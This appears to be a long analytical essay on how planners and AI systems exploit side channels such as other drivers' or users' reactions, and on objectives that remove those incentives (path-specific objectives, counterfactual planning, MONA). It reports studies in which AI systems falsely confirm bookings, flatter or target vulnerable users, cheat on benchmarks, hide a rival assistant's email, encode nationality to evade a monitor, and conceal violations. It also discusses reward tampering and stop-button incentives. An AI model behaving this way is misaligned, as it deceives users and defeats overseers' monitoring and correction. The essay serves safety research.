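- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.
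- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. They enjoyed it if they did, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model explored only by random variation in its replies. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

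Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding such replies. The background information described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. An average over all users would barely show the problem, and the model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

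Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's test scores, which could make a harmful model look safe. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned a tactic that was harder to recognise. It steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

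Williams and colleagues simulated the users, and they call the advice set-up unrealistic. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions. They also say that paid raters may be safer than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it and so can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Similarly, the Go program cannot manipulate people because it has no information about them. Limiting a system's information about its audience can therefore give people protection that limiting its output to text does not.

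Short horizons gave no protection here. Although each conversation lasted only one or two turns, the system could benefit from a lie before the user discovered it. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### Telling signalling from exploitation

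An obvious objection to banning a system from affecting other drivers is that all driving influences other people, so the ban would amount to a ban on driving. Brake lights make the driver behind slow down, and a driver who edges towards a gap is asking someone to make room. A car that never did this might wait a very long time at a busy junction, or stop so unexpectedly that somebody ran into it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* presents influence as a way to make traffic safer.

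Engineers can begin a more useful test by rescoring the plan the car chose, with everyone else behaving as they would have if the car had stayed in its lane. If the plan loses its advantage, it depended on changing what people did. That alone doesn't make the plan wrong, so the test needs two further questions, though these are a suggestion and not an established standard.

1. Would the action still work if the other person knew what the system was doing and why?
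2. Does it leave that person about as well off as ordinary, considerate driving (or honest advice) would have?

Indicating before a merge passes both questions, because it works better the more clearly people understand it. Backing up at a junction also passes both, provided the car then waits. The false booking confirmation fails the first question, as does lunging at a gap the car would never take. Blocking two lanes passes the first question, since a driver who understands exactly what is happening still can't get by, but it fails the second. Cruising in a jam to avoid a parking charge also passes the first and fails the second.

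The second question is hard to answer when people don't agree on what ordinary driving is. Merging into dense traffic nearly always delays someone by a second or two, and what counts as considerate in one city may look timid or rude in another. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) suggests that a designer might penalise a car for making others manoeuvre abruptly. Engineers could measure this, but the penalty would miss a street that gradually slows to 2 km/h, because no one there manoeuvres abruptly. Small inconveniences also add up, as they did for the resident with the driveway, so a manoeuvre that passes the test for one car may fail it for a fleet.

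Both questions become less reliable when a system changes what people want. A reader whom a recommender has drawn into one subject may be happy with the result, and so may a user whose chatbot has encouraged a bad habit, but either might have answered differently before the change. The earlier answer isn't always the better one, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues likewise say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

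The calculation also requires access to the planner and a model of other people's reactions that engineers can hold fixed. City officials observing cars from the street have neither, and Millard-Ball doubts that they could tell a cruising car from one on a legitimate errand. A chatbot trained on ratings may have no separate model of its users' reactions to hold fixed. In that case, testers have to compare its replies to different kinds of user, and they will miss any targeted group they don't think to include.

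## What the world model contains, and how growing capability changes it

People's reactions affect the scores of recommenders and chatbots, so these systems can raise their scores by influencing people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, never tried to frighten him. In principle, it could have spelled out a death threat in stones using only legal moves, and a frightened player might resign.

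AlphaGo didn't do this, because its model of the game doesn't represent fear. The model contains the positions of the stones and the rules, and the opponent appears in it only as a source of legal moves. A faster computer would search more sequences of moves inside the same model. A bigger board would have room for clearer letters, but AlphaGo would still model only the game.

### The argument in steps

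This is the best case I know of for thinking that a restriction can hold however capable the system becomes. It has four premises:

1. The system chooses actions by a score that it calculates inside a world model.
2. The model is *closed*, meaning that it has a fixed list of states and rules that learning cannot extend.
3. Nothing in the model represents the side channel (here, the opponent's fear).
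4. Every score that shapes the system during training also comes from inside the model.

Therefore, no amount of extra computing power will make the system choose an action for its effect through the side channel.

The argument is valid because the model gives a sequence of actions a the same score, J(a), whether the opponent is calm or terrified. More computing power helps the program find the sequence with the highest J, but it doesn't change which sequence that is. Learning doesn't by itself invalidate the argument either. AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself, but everything it learned was about positions on a board.

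The conclusion covers only the effects that the system chooses an action to produce. A brilliant move may still unnerve the opponent as a side effect, just as Waymo's cars disturbed a resident even though the disturbance did not benefit them.

People have tried to extend the argument to a system that picks shares and can request Wikipedia pages to inform itself. Some requests might exploit a flaw in the website's software, but the system will never send one for that purpose if its model treats a request only as a way to get an article. I find this much less convincing than the Go case. Wikipedia has articles about software flaws and the people who run websites, so a system that learns from what it reads won't have a closed model for long.

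The Go case also depends on how AlphaGo trained. If it had practised against an accurate simulation of a human player, including the player's nerves, it might well have learned to intimidate opponents, especially if the simulated player never got used to being intimidated.

### What greater capability changes

Each premise can fail. Sometimes it fails because the system has become more capable, and sometimes because of something its designers chose to do.

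If engineers replace a hand-written traffic model with a network trained on recorded traffic, the network will learn any pattern that improves its predictions, including how drivers react when a car pulls out. A larger network trained on more data will learn subtler reactions. Engineers choose whether to use a model that can grow, but once they do, the model will cover more of the world as capability increases.

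These systems also have good reasons to model other people, because doing so can make the task easier as well as improve predictions. Finding a way to win at Go against every possible reply is PSPACE-hard on boards of arbitrary size, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. If a program can simulate its opponent's replies, it needs to find only one winning sequence of moves, and it can check a candidate by running the simulation. Problems of this kind are in the class NP, and computer scientists believe they are generally easier than PSPACE-hard problems.

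**A longer horizon** adds no states to the model, but it brings later effects into the score. Suppose a car approaching roadworks can straddle two lanes so that nobody passes it, which loses 3 seconds now and saves 40 seconds in the queue a minute later. A six-second horizon counts only the loss, while a two-minute horizon counts a net gain of 37 seconds. The horizon is also a design choice, but faster computers and better search make long horizons practical.

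When a system is trained on real outcomes, the evaluation signal can reflect effects that no model contains, as it did for the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals. One reply to the AlphaGo argument gives a hypothetical example involving a chess program. The program's search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system closes other programs to free some, and the chess program plays better with the extra memory. Training would favour this behaviour, although nothing in the chess program represents other programs. Engineers could prevent it by capping the program's memory, if they anticipated the problem. This failure doesn't require a capable system, since it comes entirely from the choice of what to score.

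**A general pretrained model as the planner.** A large language model has already learned about fear, bribes, cameras and software testing before anyone gives it a driving task or a board game. The people who build a planner from it choose the model, but they don't choose each thing it knows, and more capable models generally know more of these things. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that Anthropic rolled back after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. Unlike AlphaGo, an agent of this kind can write for a reader nobody told it about.

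Operators who add tools loosen the restriction itself, because each tool adds action variables. This is a design choice, though operators have more reason to give tools to a system that can use them well. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on bank transfers. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests with and without a working transfer tool.

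Without the tool, Llama never proposed breaking the rules. With it, Llama broke or tried to break them in 63% of ordinary requests and in 85% of those that described the transfer ambiguously. Mistral went from no violations to 76% on the ambiguous requests, but stayed at zero on the ordinary ones. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases. On requests that described an emergency, its rate was 18% both with and without the tool.

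The comparison is also slightly biased against tools, because it compares what a model writes when it can't act with what it does when it can. I still take it as a warning against assuming that test results from a text-only version of a system carry over to the version with tools.

### One overtaking manoeuvre in three models

The effect of a wider model is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. A car doing 25 m/s comes up behind a lorry doing 15 m/s on a road with one lane in each direction. To get past, the car has to gain 80 metres on the lorry, which takes 8 seconds. An oncoming car is 360 metres away, also doing 25 m/s. The first car's planner can set only steering, acceleration and braking, and it plans ten seconds ahead.

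In a model with fixed traffic, the two cars close at 50 m/s and meet after 7.2 seconds, before the overtaking car is back in its lane, so the planner predicts a collision and waits.

If the model also includes drivers who react, it predicts that the oncoming driver will take a second to notice and then brake at 3 m/s². After 8 seconds that driver has covered about 127 metres instead of 200, the overtaking car has covered 200, and they are still 33 metres apart. The plan avoids a collision, but only by forcing the oncoming driver to slow from 25 m/s to 4 m/s. If the objective doesn't penalize that, overtaking now looks better than waiting.

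| World model | Strategies the planner can now evaluate correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed traffic | Follow the lorry; wait for a long enough gap; overtake when the road is clear |
| Reacting drivers | Pull out and rely on the oncoming driver to brake; drive close behind the lorry so that it speeds up or pulls over; edge out to see who gives way |
| General model of the world | Weave so that the lorry driver thinks the car is faulty and lets it pass; drive politely near police or test engineers and push elsewhere; push often enough that local drivers learn to give way |

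The strategies in the last row are my own illustrations. The final one would also need a planning horizon of weeks, but none of them needs a new action variable.

A better model can also remove strategies that wouldn't work, while leaving those that would. With a saving of 5 units and a collision penalty of 10,000, as before, the break-even risk is 1 in 2,000. If a more accurate model shows that 1 driver in 500 is looking at a phone, the expected penalty rises to 20 units and the car stays behind the lorry.

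### Driving systems built on general models

Classical planners such as the one by Taş and colleagues use written equations and a cost function. Some newer driving systems instead start from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, announced in 2025, turns camera images into a short written explanation of the situation and a path for the car to follow. The car still follows that path by steering, accelerating and braking, so the list of action variables can be as short as before.

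An AI system's world model is much harder to describe than the list of variables the system can set. An engineer can read through a classical planner's state variables and confirm that none of them represents a police officer. Nobody can list everything that a network represents when it has learned from text about drivers, insurance claims and crash tests. This makes it almost impossible to check the third premise of the AlphaGo argument, that nothing in the model represents the side channel.

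The objective also changes, which partly offsets the risk from the network's greater knowledge of people. Systems of this kind typically begin by imitating recorded human driving. Pure imitation doesn't reward new strategies, however much the network knows about people, although it will reproduce the pushiness of the drivers in its data. The protection weakens if engineers then use reinforcement learning to raise a driving score, or have the system generate many paths and keep the one with the best predicted result. Both methods search for behavior that scores well, and that search can use what the network learned in pretraining.

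I therefore worry less about the knowledge in such a network than about how much optimisation happens on top of it. But companies will want both, because the appeal of these systems is that they might handle rare situations that no engineer specified.

### Language-model agents with few outputs

There is little public evidence about driving systems of this kind finding unintended ways to raise their score, but a lot about language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over several steps, usually with tools. Most of that evidence comes from agents that can run commands on a computer, so it is more relevant to general models with goals than to systems limited to a short list of outputs. A few experiments did keep the outputs narrow.

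*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight tests, one of which resembles the restricted car. The model is an email assistant that can only mark each message "read" or "ignore". One message suggests that the user replace the email assistant with a better one. In a control version, the message suggests replacing a different assistant. The researchers count it as gaming if the model hides the first message more often than the second. A model that can only choose between two labels can therefore still affect whether the user hears about a rival, provided that it knows what a rival is.

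In another test, the model answers multiple-choice questions after learning that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This test had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. Gaming here is weak evidence of ingenuity, because the model learns how to do it from the prompt. It is also debatable what an obedient system should do when someone tells it how the grader works. All the leading models in the study gamed most of the eight tests at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

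*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses small grid worlds where an agent can only choose from a fixed list of moves. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one of them, a shortcut runs through an area that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. But the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like indifference to the supervisor than like exploiting the supervisor's absence.

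Their boat race has a similar problem. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded square instead of going round the course, while a Qwen3 reasoning model completed laps as intended. Çağatan and Zhao call the back-and-forth an exploit, but it earned a visible reward of 9.4, while the laps earned 24.1 and a better hidden score. The prompts also didn't tell the agents what the task was. When the researchers told another Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

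The training experiments are more troubling. When smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained directly on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit early and then stopped exploring. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this.

### Agents with more tools

With wider access, models can cheat at very high rates. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task disallows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

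The cheating made the result almost unusable. METR wanted to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, if those attempts were excluded. Even when side-channel strategies do no damage, they prevent people from determining what the system can do.

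*CheatBench* contrasts directly with AlphaGo. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents a favourable position in chess or Go and asked them to beat another model. The agents could also come across a game engine they weren't supposed to consult, and consulting it or trying to counted as cheating. The benchmark covers nine other kinds of task, including mathematical research, creative writing, locating photographs and fixing software, each with a planted opportunity to cheat.

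| Agent | Cheating in board games (%) | Average over all ten categories (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 78 |

AlphaGo would score zero on the board games because it could not represent the opportunity. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored zero, but the reason must be different, since both took opportunities in other categories (DeepSeek in every episode of several). Their zeros depend on the models' dispositions and the details of the task, so I think this kind of safety is more fragile than AlphaGo's.

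How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the prompt and on the software around the model. In a rerun of another group's chess test, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the prompt no longer asked for a win against the best chess programs. GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, over twenty games each. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the benchmark's prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's average from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. Swapping the software that connects Muse Spark 1.3 to its tools raised its cheating rate from 42% to 97%, excluding Sycophancy from both averages.

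### Do the rates rise with capability?

An agent has to notice an opportunity and then act on it, so its rate of cheating is roughly

P(cheats) = P(finds the opportunity) × P(uses it, once found).

If an agent finds half of its opportunities to cheat and uses 40% of those, it cheats 20% of the time. A more capable agent with the same disposition that finds all of them cheats 40% of the time. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with later models on matched tasks. The older models found fewer opportunities but also used a smaller share of the ones they found, so the ability to find opportunities can't fully explain the difference in cheating.

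Training seems to account for much of the rest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier level. The average increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. Some of this increase reflects competence, since a few of the models without this training got stuck before they had a chance to game anything. More reasoning time had a weaker effect, which varied from test to test.

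Other evidence suggests that cheating does not simply increase with capability. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, make a substantial difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never used an exploit, completed 88.5% and 86.2% of the tasks, more than GPT-4o, which occasionally used one.

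Models can also avoid a shortcut if the task gives them an acceptable alternative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming fell substantially, though not to zero, when a model could say that it was unable to finish. This seems to me the most useful of the hopeful results because it takes little effort to implement. For a driving planner, the equivalent is being allowed to stop and wait without a severe penalty.

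Models' reports of their own violations are less dependable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the violation. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

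Low rates are therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR says, they may have improved or they may have learned to avoid detection. Claude Opus 5.5's 11% is good news if the model has improved, but *CheatBench* can't rule out that it has learned to avoid detection, because the benchmark only measures whether agents take the opportunities that its designers planted.

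### Does capability bring goal-directedness?

A wide world model is dangerous only if something uses it to search for better scores. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that capable systems will generally do this. She distinguishes systems that consistently maximise some measure from "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot might tidy a house reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to make the house cleaner, so it is unlikely to discover a strange new one.

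Grace also thinks the market may favour such systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will pay for something milder. Eric Drexler argues against assuming that every capable problem-solver will resemble an animal, because animals are single actors that had to struggle to survive and reproduce, and AI systems have no such history.

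Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, start from the task instead of the system. They consider work on the scale of curing cancer, where people can describe the result they want but not the steps, and where the obstacles are new and varied. Nobody can store a response to every obstacle in advance, and it takes far less computation to work out what would still lead to the result when an obstacle appears. A system that does this reliably is, for practical purposes, choosing actions by their outcomes. It also has to learn facts and skills it didn't start with, and requiring people to approve each one slows the work to human speed. Such a task therefore rules out a closed model, in the terms of the AlphaGo argument.

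Barnett and Gillen call a constraint "shallow" if it is easy to state but doesn't serve its purpose once something optimises against it. A ban on false statements is shallow because a speaker can mislead with true ones. A deeper constraint refers to the result, such as whether the listener ends up with less accurate beliefs. By this standard, leaving "disable other cars" off a car's list of action variables is shallow. Search can't get around the missing control itself, as it can with most rules, but the car can still defeat the purpose of keeping other cars moving by parking across the road.

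The two sides disagree less about driving than about science. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI can be both useful and safe on easier tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, and most driving is repetitive enough to count as an easier task. Grace's household robot is a good analogy for a car that imitates good drivers, but not for a classical planner, which actually maximises a score many times a second. When such a planner is safe, it is because its model is small.

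The weak point in Grace's economic argument, when applied to cars, is that some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Grace concedes that buyers will therefore probably accept more goal-directedness than is good for society. A passenger will complain about a car that brakes too hard, but has no reason to complain about one that gets home four minutes sooner by making strangers brake.

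## Changing the objective so that side channels earn nothing

A self-driving car benefits from frightening other drivers only because their reactions affect its score. Engineers can remove that benefit by changing how the car is scored, without changing its control of the steering and brakes. To do this, they need to know all the ways the controls can affect the score.

### Drawing the routes

A *causal influence diagram* shows these routes as arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use three kinds of node: decisions, which the system makes; utilities, which add up to its objective; and everything else. A small diagram for the restricted car might contain these chains:

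- steering and braking → the car's path → collisions
- steering and braking → other drivers' choices → collisions
- weather → collisions
- steering and braking → residents' annoyance

Collisions are the only utility node here. A system has a *control incentive* on a variable if its score depends on how it influences that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

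Other drivers' choices lie on such a chain, so the car may gain by influencing them. The weather isn't on one because no arrow leads from the steering to it, and residents' annoyance isn't because no arrow leads from it to the score. The car may still annoy residents, as Waymo's cars did, but it gains nothing by doing so.

The exact definition compares two expected scores. The system has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is an action d for which

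E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the score, and U(X_d) is the score when X responds as if the system had chosen d, while everything else follows from its actual choice. Suppose a car overtakes a lorry and relies on an oncoming driver to brake. If that driver responded as if the car had stayed behind the lorry, they would not brake and would hit the car. The crash would change the score, so the car has a control incentive on the driver's braking.

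An earlier test, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), checked for a path from the variable to the objective but not whether the system could influence the variable, so it would have flagged the weather. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, concluded that the older analysis overstated a system's incentives.

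The newer test is still coarse. It rules out an incentive when the diagram has no chain, whatever the numbers are, but when there is a chain, it doesn't show whether the incentive is strong or negligible. Any realistic diagram of traffic has a chain from steering through other drivers to collisions, so the test flags every car that shares a road with other drivers.

The method also depends on designers drawing the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues list this among its limitations, and it is the most serious one for side channels because designers cannot draw a route they have not thought of. Nobody would have drawn an arrow for the radio signals that Bird and Layzell's circuits picked up, so that experiment would have passed the test.

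### Scoring only the approved routes

Steering really does affect other drivers, and their choices really do affect collisions, so engineers cannot delete either arrow from the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, delete it from the calculation of the score instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers pick out the part of the state, Z, that the system should not use as a means to an end.
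2. They choose a default action ā and estimate Z_ā, the way Z would develop after it.
3. The software gives each candidate action a the score U(a, Z_ā), as if Z developed in the default way whatever the system did.
4. The system carries out the best-scoring action in the real world, where Z responds normally.

Z_ā is the same for every candidate action, so the system cannot raise its score by influencing Z.

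Suppose the car behind the lorry in the earlier example faces an oncoming car, and that waiting carries a penalty of 5 and a collision 10,000. If the car's model predicts that the oncoming driver will brake in response, overtaking carries no penalty and the car pulls out. With "stay behind the lorry" as the default, the path-specific score uses the oncoming driver's predicted behaviour if the car stays back, which doesn't include braking. Overtaking then leads to a predicted collision and a penalty of 10,000, so the car waits. If the oncoming driver were slowing down anyway, say for a junction, the default prediction would include that and the car could use the gap.

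Farquhar and colleagues show the same pattern in a small simulated world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge that person into a river. The researchers froze the person's position in the score and then checked the results against a hidden penalty of 11 for barging:

| Agent | Average reward | With the hidden penalty |
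| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a random action 10% of the time | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent takes the long path. If a random action pushes the person into the river, the agent then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. It has no incentive either to push the person or to avoid pushing them.

That indifference could be dangerous in traffic. Suppose a car edges out and startles a cyclist, who swerves in front of a bus. If the score assumes that the cyclist rides straight on, the swerve doesn't count against the plan. One possible remedy is to score each plan twice, with real reactions and with default ones, and keep the lower score. A reaction could then lower a plan's score but never raise it, so the crash would count. However, the car would again have a reason to influence any reaction that lowered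 its score.

The method also prevents the car from making some useful manoeuvres. In dense traffic, a car can merge only if another driver makes room, and a score that assumes nobody will treats every such merge as a crash. The designers would need a default that includes ordinary courtesy, so they would again have to agree on what ordinary driving is.

### When the effect happens anyway

Farquhar and colleagues recommend their method for parts of the state that they call *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their example is a person's political beliefs. The method makes such a state safe only if it is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely damage it. They compare a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

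Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. They reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see, but selected the best recommenders using a score that treated readers' interests as fixed. Interests drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because accurate recommendations keep showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations changed interests somewhat. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between environments, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

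Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had raised a related objection, which Farquhar and colleagues accept. An effect that earns no reward may still occur alongside one that does. The article a reader would most like to click on today may also be the one that radicalises them, in which case a recommender rewarded only for today's click will still radicalise them. A car that passes close to cyclists to save time may likewise scare them off the road, even when it earns nothing from their absence.

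Designers also need to start with the causal diagram, a way to observe the delicate state, and a forecast of how that state would develop by default. Beyond a single time step, they cannot determine from experiments alone how much of an effect travelled by each route, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. Somebody must also decide which parts of the state are delicate, which is partly an ethical question.

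### Planning in a deliberately altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a similar idea to systems that plan with a learned world model. The learning system models the real world as accurately as it can. Engineers then make an altered copy of this model, called the *planning world*, and cut or reroute every chain in it that runs from the decision through a protected variable to the score. The software finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real world.

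His main example is a machine that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. It can make 10 clips per time step, or spend a step typing in a new function that pays 10^10000 for anything. Over two steps, ignoring discounting, the totals are

- make clips twice: 10 + 10 = 20
- tamper, then collect: 0 + 10^10000.

Without this change, even a 1% chance of success would make tampering the better choice. With it, the machine plans as if the function now in the terminal will score every future step, whatever anyone types in later. Tampering first then earns 0 + 10 = 10, which is less than making clips earns, so the machine makes clips. People can still update the function, because each new round of planning uses whatever function is in the terminal at that time.

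Holtman treats an emergency stop button in the same way. Pressing the button in the planning world has no effect on the machine, so a plan gains nothing directly by protecting the machine from being switched off. It could still gain indirectly. For example, a plan might involve threatening people into helping make paperclips, and threats work better on people who cannot reach the button. The machine could also turn the metal in the terminal into paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply cheaper scrap nearby. He regards stopping a second machine built by the first as an unsolved problem, since the first has no reason to give it a stop button.

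One of Holtman's designs, an *oracle* whose only action is to display an answer on a screen, is close to a restricted system. An oracle that scores well when its predictions come true could choose self-fulfilling ones. He therefore has it plan in a world where people always see a blank screen, and scores each answer by how well it predicts that world. The oracle then can't raise its score by influencing readers. But if the screen is never blank in reality, the learning system has no direct data on what people do when it is. The answers are also harder to use if people in the blank-screen world would consult another oracle.

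Older driving planners that hold other cars' paths fixed already work in an altered world, although their designers usually did this for simplicity. An engineer with a better traffic model could do it on purpose by predicting the traffic once, for a car that stays in its lane, and testing every plan against that prediction. This is harder with a general pretrained network. Engineers can freeze an output they can read, such as another car's predicted path, but they can't freeze the network's estimate of a police officer's suspicion if they don't know where the network represents it.

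The paper contains definitions and worked examples but no experiments on trained systems, and Holtman does not claim that the method removes all risk. A planner designed to predict inaccurately will sometimes choose badly. Holtman notes that, in the extreme case, deleting the whole objective makes a system indifferent to everything but also useless.

### Cutting off later rewards

Path-specific objectives and counterfactual planning both require engineers to name the variable they want to protect. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead limit how far ahead training rewards a system for planning, which doesn't require engineers to know the side channel. They consider it sensible to restrict a system to low-risk actions when people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given outcome, but they write that in the real world there are usually very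 many ways.

Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score from an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it trains the action at step i to maximise

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A set-up that earns nothing today can therefore pay off tomorrow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the same action to maximise

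r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the earlier example, a car loses 3 seconds by straddling two lanes near roadworks and saves 40 later, so ordinary training credits it with 37 seconds. Under MONA it gets −3 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees a car blocking two lanes is unlikely to approve. Nobody has to work out in advance how blocking the lanes would help the car.

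Farquhar and colleagues use the path test from causal influence diagrams to prove that the training objective gives the system no control incentive on later states or rewards. The system still has a control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the approval, so it can still gain by impressing the overseer.

### Three tests of MONA

The first two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. In the first, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the reward was lower and the code was better.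 Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, with the same graders and the same rewards at each step.

In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

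With ordinary training, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One summary said that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the new summary warned that the same income left her very little to spend. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA-trained model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

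The third test was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, while those trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents with a one-step horizon often failed to finish the task, but agents with a somewhat longer horizon could still finish it without learning to block the camera.

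A fourth experiment, in which pairs of agents bid in repeated auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled into it.

### What MONA leaves open

The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan test, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the researchers used the resulting reward as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its summaries. Similarly, an overseer who checks journey times before approving a car's manoeuvre would bring back the reward for blocking the road, and so would a company that keeps whichever version of its software has the best monthly results.

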